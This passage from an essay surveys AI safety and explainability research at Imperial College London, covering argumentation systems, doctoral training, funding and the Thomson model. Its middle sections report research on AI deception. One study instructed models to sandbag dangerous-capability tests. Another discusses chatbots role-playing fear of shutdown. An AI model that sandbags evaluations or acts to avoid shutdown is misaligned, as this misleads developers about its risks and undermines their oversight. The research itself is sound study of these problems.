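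Their results also show that accuracy depends heavily on the scoring method. When GPT-4o mini was tested on the misconceptions with a neutral start, asking it directly for scores gave 75% accuracy. One of the other methods gave 51%, about the same as tossing a coin.

Another remedy is to have a different model score the arguments. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used three small models to write the arguments and GPT-4o mini to score them. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini gave two obviously made-up arguments scores of 0.05 each, so they had little effect on the verdict. The combination was significantly more accurate than GPT-4o mini alone. However, the scorer is still a language model and can make mistakes.

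Better scores would still not show how the model reasons. Freedman and colleagues call their explanations faithful, which is true of the last step, because anyone with the scores can recompute the verdict. But nobody can see why the model gave an argument a score of 0.8 instead of 0.3, so this part of the explanation is as shallow as the explanations ADIX was supposed to improve on.

They answer that users can inspect the arguments and overrule the scores. In one example, the model wrongly rejected a true claim because it had scored a fallacious objection at 0.9. When a user spots the fallacy and lowers the score to 0.5, the verdict becomes "true".

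This works if the user knows enough to recognise a bad argument. But the rule also applies mistaken corrections, so a confident user can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Freedman and colleagues planned to test the method with people, but they reported only its accuracy without human input. The method seems most useful to experts, such as doctors, who can judge the arguments.

The group's work in 2026 relies even more on such corrections. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public website where people can change scores with a slider, add arguments, or upload documents for the model to draw on. The website handles one yes/no question at a time and works only with OpenAI's models. The system itself generates at most two layers of arguments, to avoid overloading users.

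Corrections on the website affect only the current case, so the same mistake can recur in the next one. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* with ArgEval, a system they tested on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads the clinical guidelines, lists the possible treatments and writes general arguments for and against each one, with conditions for when each argument applies. For example, one objection applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of how well they can function.

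For each patient, the system drops the arguments whose conditions are not met and applies the same rule to the rest. A doctor who corrects an argument therefore corrects it for every later patient to whom it applies. In one case study, corrections made on a single case substantially improved the results on others. ArgEval performed about as well as a reasoning model and used much less computation per case. However, a doctor's mistake would also carry over to later patients, so a hospital would need to control who can make changes.

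### A definition of deception

Users will find it harder to correct a system that is trying to mislead them. Rhys Ward, then a doctoral student at Imperial, worked with Toni, Belardinelli and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Under their definition, one agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other to believe the statement, the statement is false, and the deceiver does not believe it.

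To apply this to machines, they define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the statement to be false. It intends an effect if the effect is a reason for its choice, so that it might have chosen differently if the effect were guaranteed whatever it chose. Like Lomuscio's definition of knowledge, these definitions do not require the agent to have a mind.

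In their example, a war game, an army is either strong or weak and can hold its position or retreat. Its opponent sees what it does but not how strong it is, and wants to attack only a weak army. A weak army would rather retreat, but it holds its position so that the opponent will think it is strong. The opponent stays away, just as it would if it had seen a strong army. If the opponent were certain to stay away, the weak army would retreat. The weak army's behaviour meets all three conditions, although it never states anything false. A chatbot that repeats an error from its training data, and would itself act on that error, is not deceiving anyone.

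Ward and his co-authors ran experiments with game-playing agents and with language models whose goal was to have their answers judged truthful. Such a model can gain from a false answer that the judge accepts. The researchers reduced deception by changing the training objective so that the agent no longer gained by influencing the other party's decision.

Ward continued this work in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), again with co-authors including Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, which develops the definition of intention. *AI Sandbagging* (2024), by Teun van der Weij, Ward and others, is about models that hide what they can do. The researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and they did so while still performing well on general tests. A developer who relied on the dangerous-knowledge tests would have thought the models safer than they were.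 Because the models were following instructions, the experiment shows that they can underperform selectively but doesn't show that they would do so without being told to.

### Shanahan and chatbots as characters

Shanahan asks what we mean when we say that a chatbot believes or wants something. Most of this work comes from Shanahan's time at DeepMind. According to Edge's *Murray Shanahan*, Shanahan moved there in 2017 and kept the Imperial professorship part-time. Imperial College London's *Emeritus and honorary staff* now lists Shanahan as Emeritus Professor in Artificial Intelligence, although Shanahan's own page there still gives the older title of Professor of Cognitive Robotics.

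The best-known paper, *Role play with large language models*, appeared in *Nature* in 2023. Shanahan signed it from both DeepMind and Imperial, and his co-authors, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, were from EleutherAI. The paper explains that a language model continues text, and that a chatbot is a model whose text begins like a conversation with a helpful assistant, so it continues as such a character would. On this account, a chatbot that says it is afraid of being switched off is playing a character who is afraid, much like the AIs in the stories it was trained on.

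They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start and answers questions about it, but a chatbot can play without choosing one. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. They argue that the model similarly keeps open a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than settling on one.

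The paper points out that a chatbot that is only playing a character who wants to survive could still do real damage if it can send emails or use other tools.

Another objection is that role play normally involves an actor with beliefs of their own. The role-play account does not require such an actor behind a chatbot's characters, which makes the comparison with acting less exact. The comparison also becomes less useful as developers train models to keep to one character. If a chatbot behaved deceptively in every conversation, it would be hard to say how playing a deceiver differed from being one. There would be no difference under Ward's definition, which depends only on behaviour.

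In later work, Shanahan examines how far words we normally use for minds can be extended to AI. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he asks whether any idea of consciousness could fit AI systems that have no body, and concludes that trying to find one strains the language of consciousness to breaking point.

Another paper from that year, which Shanahan wrote with Iulia Comsa of Google DeepMind, is about introspection. He presented it at the Centre for Explainable AI's seminar in March 2026 to an audience of over 70, the second largest recorded in Imperial College London's *Explainable AI Seminars @ Imperial*. In one of the paper's two cases, a model describes how it wrote a poem. Comsa and Shanahan argue that this is not introspection, since the model may only be imitating how human writers talk about their work.

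In the other, a model correctly works out its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They accept this as a minimal form of introspection, though presumably without conscious experience. It is also hard to describe as role play, because the temperature belongs to the system itself and not to a character it is playing.

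## Doctoral training, university-wide initiatives and outside partners, 2019 to 2026

Doctoral students took part in much of the research on argument and deception. In February 2019, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes government research money, announced £100 million to train more doctoral students in AI across the country. Part of it went to a Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which King's College London leads with Imperial as its partner. According to *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (King's College London, 2019), the centre would take about 65 students in five yearly intakes from that September.

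The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI concentrates on symbolic AI, in which a system represents knowledge in an explicit language such as logic. The centre's *PhD programme* justifies this focus on the grounds that people can verify an explicit model and understand the explanations it gives. Verification and explanation were already aims of Lomuscio's and Toni's groups, and three of the centre's six founding leaders came from Imperial. Lomuscio was deputy director under Michael Luck of King's, and the co-directors included Toni and Fariba Sadri, who had helped to turn the British Nationality Act into a computer program. The centre's *People* records that all six have since left the leadership.

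Students register at the college where their main supervisor works and can take training at both colleges. Besides their own research, they do a group project with companies and study the ethics of AI. Their topics have spread well beyond logic. The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI lists one student who uses temporal logic to stop learning agents from taking unsafe actions, and several who work mainly on language models or on how neural networks work internally.

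If the centre kept to its plan, its last intake arrived in 2023. King's College London has since started its own programme, STaR-AI, which it describes as building on the centre's success. The programme's specialists come from King's departments of Informatics and Digital Humanities and its law school. Imperial has no stated role in STaR-AI, so the programme doesn't replace the funded places that Imperial's supervisors could offer through the joint centre.

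In 2019 Imperial won its own doctoral centre, in AI for healthcare. UKRI contributed £7.1 million, and money from industry and Imperial brought the total to £20 million (Brogan, *Imperial to train more leaders in artificial intelligence thanks to UKRI funding*). Aldo Faisal, who works in both Computing and Bioengineering, became its director. Its four-year courses teach clinicians, computer scientists and mathematicians to use AI in areas such as diagnosis and clinical trials. Safety matters in this work because mistakes could harm patients. But the centre chooses its topics by application, whereas the joint centre chose them by method, so a student could spend four years on diagnosis without proving anything about a model.

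### What the university-wide bodies control

Three bodies now connect AI researchers across Imperial. The oldest is AI@Imperial, a cross-faculty network that Faisal founded around 2018. It has 300 academic members, according to Imperial's *Building the future of AI*. It seems to offer contacts and meetings, while its members' posts and laboratories belong to their departments.

I-X, based at Imperial's White City campus, has also brought in new people, some through posts shared with departments. Islem Rekik, who uses AI to study brain images, belongs to both I-X and Computing. Researchers elsewhere in the university can join as affiliates. According to I-X's *Our Research*, it has 100 academics in more than 30 research initiatives. These include Lomuscio's Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab, as well as groups that study neutrinos and listen to wildlife in tropical forests. I-X supports safety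 research, but most of the work it supports applies AI to science and medicine.

The School of Convergence Science has the widest remit. It is meant to combine disciplines around large problems, and one of its four themes is Human and Artificial Intelligence. Imperial appointed the leaders in November 2024. Each theme has four co-directors who take turns as convener, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial announces 'visionary leaders' for Schools of Convergence Science*. The school launched in June 2025. *New Era Begins*, from NIHR Imperial BRC, a medical research centre at the university, lists Alessandra Russo of Computing as convener of the AI theme, with Faisal, Payam Barnaghi and Will Branford as the other co-directors. Barnaghi applies AI to medicine, and Branford is a physicist who works on energy-efficient hardware.

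They have set four missions. The first is for AI in robots and other physical systems to act safely alongside people in the 2030s. The others are to develop machines that understand emotions, hardware as efficient as a brain, and a model that can reason and design solutions across many fields. Only the first is mainly about safety. None mentions formal verification, though it would be hard to show that a robot is safe around people without something like it.

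Barnaghi says the School can set targets and direct more effort towards them. So far its power seems to come from doing this and from attracting partners, since its co-directors hold their chairs elsewhere in the university. Its first strategic partner was Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information and owns the Reuters news agency.

### The Frontier AI Research Lab

Imperial and Thomson Reuters announced a joint Frontier AI Research Lab in December 2025 and launched it on 18 May 2026. According to Ntumba's *Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London announce new Frontier AI Lab*, the partnership is to last five years, with guaranteed funding and places for more than a dozen doctoral students. Students will work with the company's scientists and have access to its data and Imperial's computing cluster.

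Russo directs the lab. The associate directors are Felix Steffek, a Cambridge law professor, and Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who heads AI research at Thomson Reuters and is a visiting professor at Imperial. At the launch, Schwarz said that it is sometimes more responsible for a model to give no answer than an unreliable one (Langley, 2026, *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership*). Imperial said the partnership would produce a language model that summer to compete with the world's best.

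*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presented that model in August. Schwarz led the project, Thomson Reuters did most of the work, and Imperial was a partner. The team started from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further for law, tax and journalism. The final training run of the large version took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The whole development cost about $40 million, including staff, experiments and payments to experts. The team presents the low cost of training as evidence that many institutions could own a frontier model, but the final run was only about 1% of the total cost. Much of the rest went on research and infrastructure that the team can reuse, but another institution would have to pay for its own.

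### How a model forgets

Training a finished model on new material can damage what it already does well, because the same connection strengths serve old skills and new ones. One remedy is rehearsal, which mixes examples of the old skills into the new training. Another is regularisation, which penalises the model for moving away from its earlier self. In a simple version, training tries to minimise:

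> error on the new material + λ × change from the old model

The developer chooses λ. Suppose one adjustment would cut the error on legal questions by 10 points and change the model by 4, while a gentler one would cut the error by 7 and change the model by 1. When λ is 0.5, the first is better, with a net gain of 8 against 6.5. When λ is 2, the gentler one is better, with a net gain of 5 against 2. A high λ therefore protects old skills, but the model learns less. Chen and colleagues used both rehearsal and regularisation throughout training.

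To choose well, a developer needs to know what the model has lost. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) argue in *CapTrack* that the usual checks of factual knowledge miss much of this loss. CapTrack combines 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the results into three groups. "Can" covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as reasoning or working in several languages. "Will" covers what it does by default, such as which requests it refuses and how long its answers are. "How" covers whether it carries out instructions properly, for example by citing the right source or keeping to a required format.

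Each result is a percentage change from the original model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%. In one example, training a Qwen model on legal material improved its results by 0.4% on a test of knowledge and 0.7% on following instructions, but lowered its performance across languages by 16.4%. A developer who looked only at the first two numbers would have concluded that the model had forgotten nothing.

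Thede and colleagues tested seven models of up to 80 billion parameters in law and medicine. Forgetting was worst when the models were trained to imitate example answers. It was milder after preference training, which shows a model two answers and makes it more likely to give the better one. Preference training could also restore some lost abilities. No remedy worked for everything. Regularisation reduced forgetting but also reduced the gains from training, as in the example with λ.

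### Training towards a constitution

Chen and colleagues also tried to change Qwen's values. They used a constitution (a written set of principles for how a model should behave) from Public AI, an open project whose text anyone can debate and adapt. One way to use a constitution is preference training, where the better answer is the one that follows it more closely. For example, if a user asks which party to vote for, an answer that compares the parties' policies might count as better than one that recommends a party.

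The joint lab used value training alone to make a separate model, Snowdon. Thomson had further training in legal knowledge, research and the use of tools. Here are some of the scores for the large versions, in percent, where higher is better:

| Test | Qwen3.5, the starting point | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests except adversarial testing | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Legal tasks for agents | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
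| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

Thomson's overall average was within a point of that of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison, and higher than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. This is impressive for a model that started more than five points lower. In a separate blind study of over 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thomson had an advantage on legal questions because it could search licensed legal databases, while the other systems could search only the web. Results on general questions were mixed.

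The safety results are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues average the last three rows and report a rise from 71.4 for Qwen to 83.6 for Thomson, but all of that rise comes from political neutrality. Thomson did worse than Qwen on both robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area of mild forgetting, but robustness fell by more than coding did. Snowdon lost far more than Thomson on both robustness and adversarial testing, so value training by itself seems to have weakened some of Qwen's existing protections.

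The smaller version of Thomson did better. Its robustness score rose from 48.7 to 56.3 and its score on adversarial testing barely changed, so the losses may not be inevitable. Chen and colleagues say that following the constitution "remains an aspiration". All of these figures come from tests rather than proofs.

### Safety and independence

Safety is one of the lab's declared purposes, but the lab also studies agents, information retrieval, planning and the effects of AI on jobs. Its early work is similarly mixed. Thomson is mainly an attempt to build a capable professional model. Snowdon is about values, and CapTrack is useful for safety because it can reveal, for example, that a model has become more willing to answer dangerous requests. CapTrack is only loosely connected to Imperial, because Schwarz is the only one of its four authors with a post there, and he also works for Thomson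 Reuters.

The lab has some protection from the company that funds it. The money is guaranteed for several years, an Imperial professor is in charge, and the partners have promised to publish results openly. The lab also has a steering committee, which appointed Steffek. But the company supplies data as well as money, and one of the lab's associate directors runs the company's AI research. Imperial's two announcements leave out the amount of money, who sits on the committee, and whether the company can delay a paper.

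The most important concern is that if a doctoral student found a serious flaw in Thomson, the company would have a reason to keep it quiet for a while, because it sells products in the same field. Chen and colleagues did publish figures that count against their own model, which is a good sign, but a finding that could lose the company customers would be a stronger test of openness.

### BOLD and NVIDIA's computing

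Public funding resumed on a larger scale in June 2026 with the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI, is providing £30 million over six years for Oxford, University College London (UCL) and Imperial. Jakob Foerster of Oxford directs the lab, and Antoine Cully, who works on machine learning and robotics, leads Imperial's part. The first phase will fund 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students across the three universities, according to Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*.

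UKRI wants BOLD to rethink how AI systems learn. Almost all neural networks learn by backpropagation. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. It has to store the intermediate results from every layer until it works back to that layer, which uses a lot of memory. BOLD will look for methods that need less memory and energy. It will also work on AI that collaborates with scientists, and on robots that learn from limited data.

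None of this is safety research as Lomuscio or Toni would use the term, although BOLD's leaders want its systems to operate safely in the real world. The lab may help verification most by releasing model weights and training software, as it has promised to do. Tools like Venus and VeriNet need a model's weights, which companies rarely publish for their best models. Releasing weights is also risky, because anyone who has them can try to train the safeguards away.

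In mid-October 2026 the chip company NVIDIA promised $250 million worth of computing for AI safety research in Britain, at $50 million a year for five years. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in Imperial's student newspaper, lists BOLD, its sister lab at UCL and Imperial itself among the recipients. Carrillo quotes NVIDIA's press release, in which the company describes the purpose as "agentic safety and security research", where "agentic" refers to AI systems that act on their own. NVIDIA was already collaborating with BOLD, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab festival launches*.

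The terms make the gift less generous than the headline figure. Researchers will get computing time from NVIDIA's cloud partners, and there was no final agreement when the news broke (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*). The dollar value also depends on how NVIDIA prices the time. By late October, Imperial had not said which departments or projects would benefit.

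Computing power would help some of Imperial's safety researchers more than others. Experiments on large language models need a lot of it, and the best verification tools now run on graphics processors like NVIDIA's. It would do little for researchers working out what a system should be allowed to do. It also can't be used to pay salaries, so it can't make up for the end of the joint doctoral centre's intakes.

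### Who does what now

Russo's own research shows that the department's logical tradition continues alongside this work on large models. Her group writes programs that learn rules from examples. Suppose a building admits Ann, who is on the staff and has a valid badge. It refuses Bob, a member of staff whose badge has expired, and Cal, a visitor with a valid badge. "Admit all staff" would wrongly let in Bob, and "admit anyone with a valid badge" would let in Cal. The program looks for the simplest rule that fits all three cases:

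> admit X if
> X is on the staff, and
> X has a valid badge.

This reverses the method of the Nationality Act program, whose developers started with the rules and applied them to cases. The learned rules are just as easy to read. Because real records contain mistakes, the group's programs can leave an odd case unexplained when fitting it would make the rules much more complicated. I-X says the group has proved that its methods are sound and complete, which roughly means that the rules they learn are real solutions and that they can find every solution of the permitted form. A learned rule can still be wrong for the next visitor despite this proof, because three cases can fit more than one policy.

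Most of the groups with a direct interest in safe or explainable AI belong to Computing, though Toni's Centre for Explainable AI and Faisal's healthcare work also involve other departments.

| Leader and group | Department | Main method or subject | Major funder, past or present, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alessio Lomuscio, Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab | Computing | Formal verification of neural networks, agents and robot swarms | Royal Academy of Engineering, DARPA |
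| Francesca Toni, Computational Logic and Argumentation | Computing | Computational argumentation for explainable AI | European Research Council, Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council |
| Francesco Belardinelli, FMAI | Computing | Shielding for agents that learn by trial and error | – |
| Dalal Alrajeh | Computing | Logic-based methods for learning and repairing software specifications | – |
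| Alessandra Russo, SPIKE | Computing | Learning readable rules from data | Thomson Reuters, for the Frontier AI Research Lab |
| Matthew Wicker | Computing | Mathematical guarantees for machine learning models | – |
| Antoine Cully, Imperial's part of BOLD | Computing | New learning methods and adaptable robots | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council |
| Aldo Faisal, doctoral centres in healthcare AI | Computing and Bioengineering | AI for diagnosis and treatment | UKRI |
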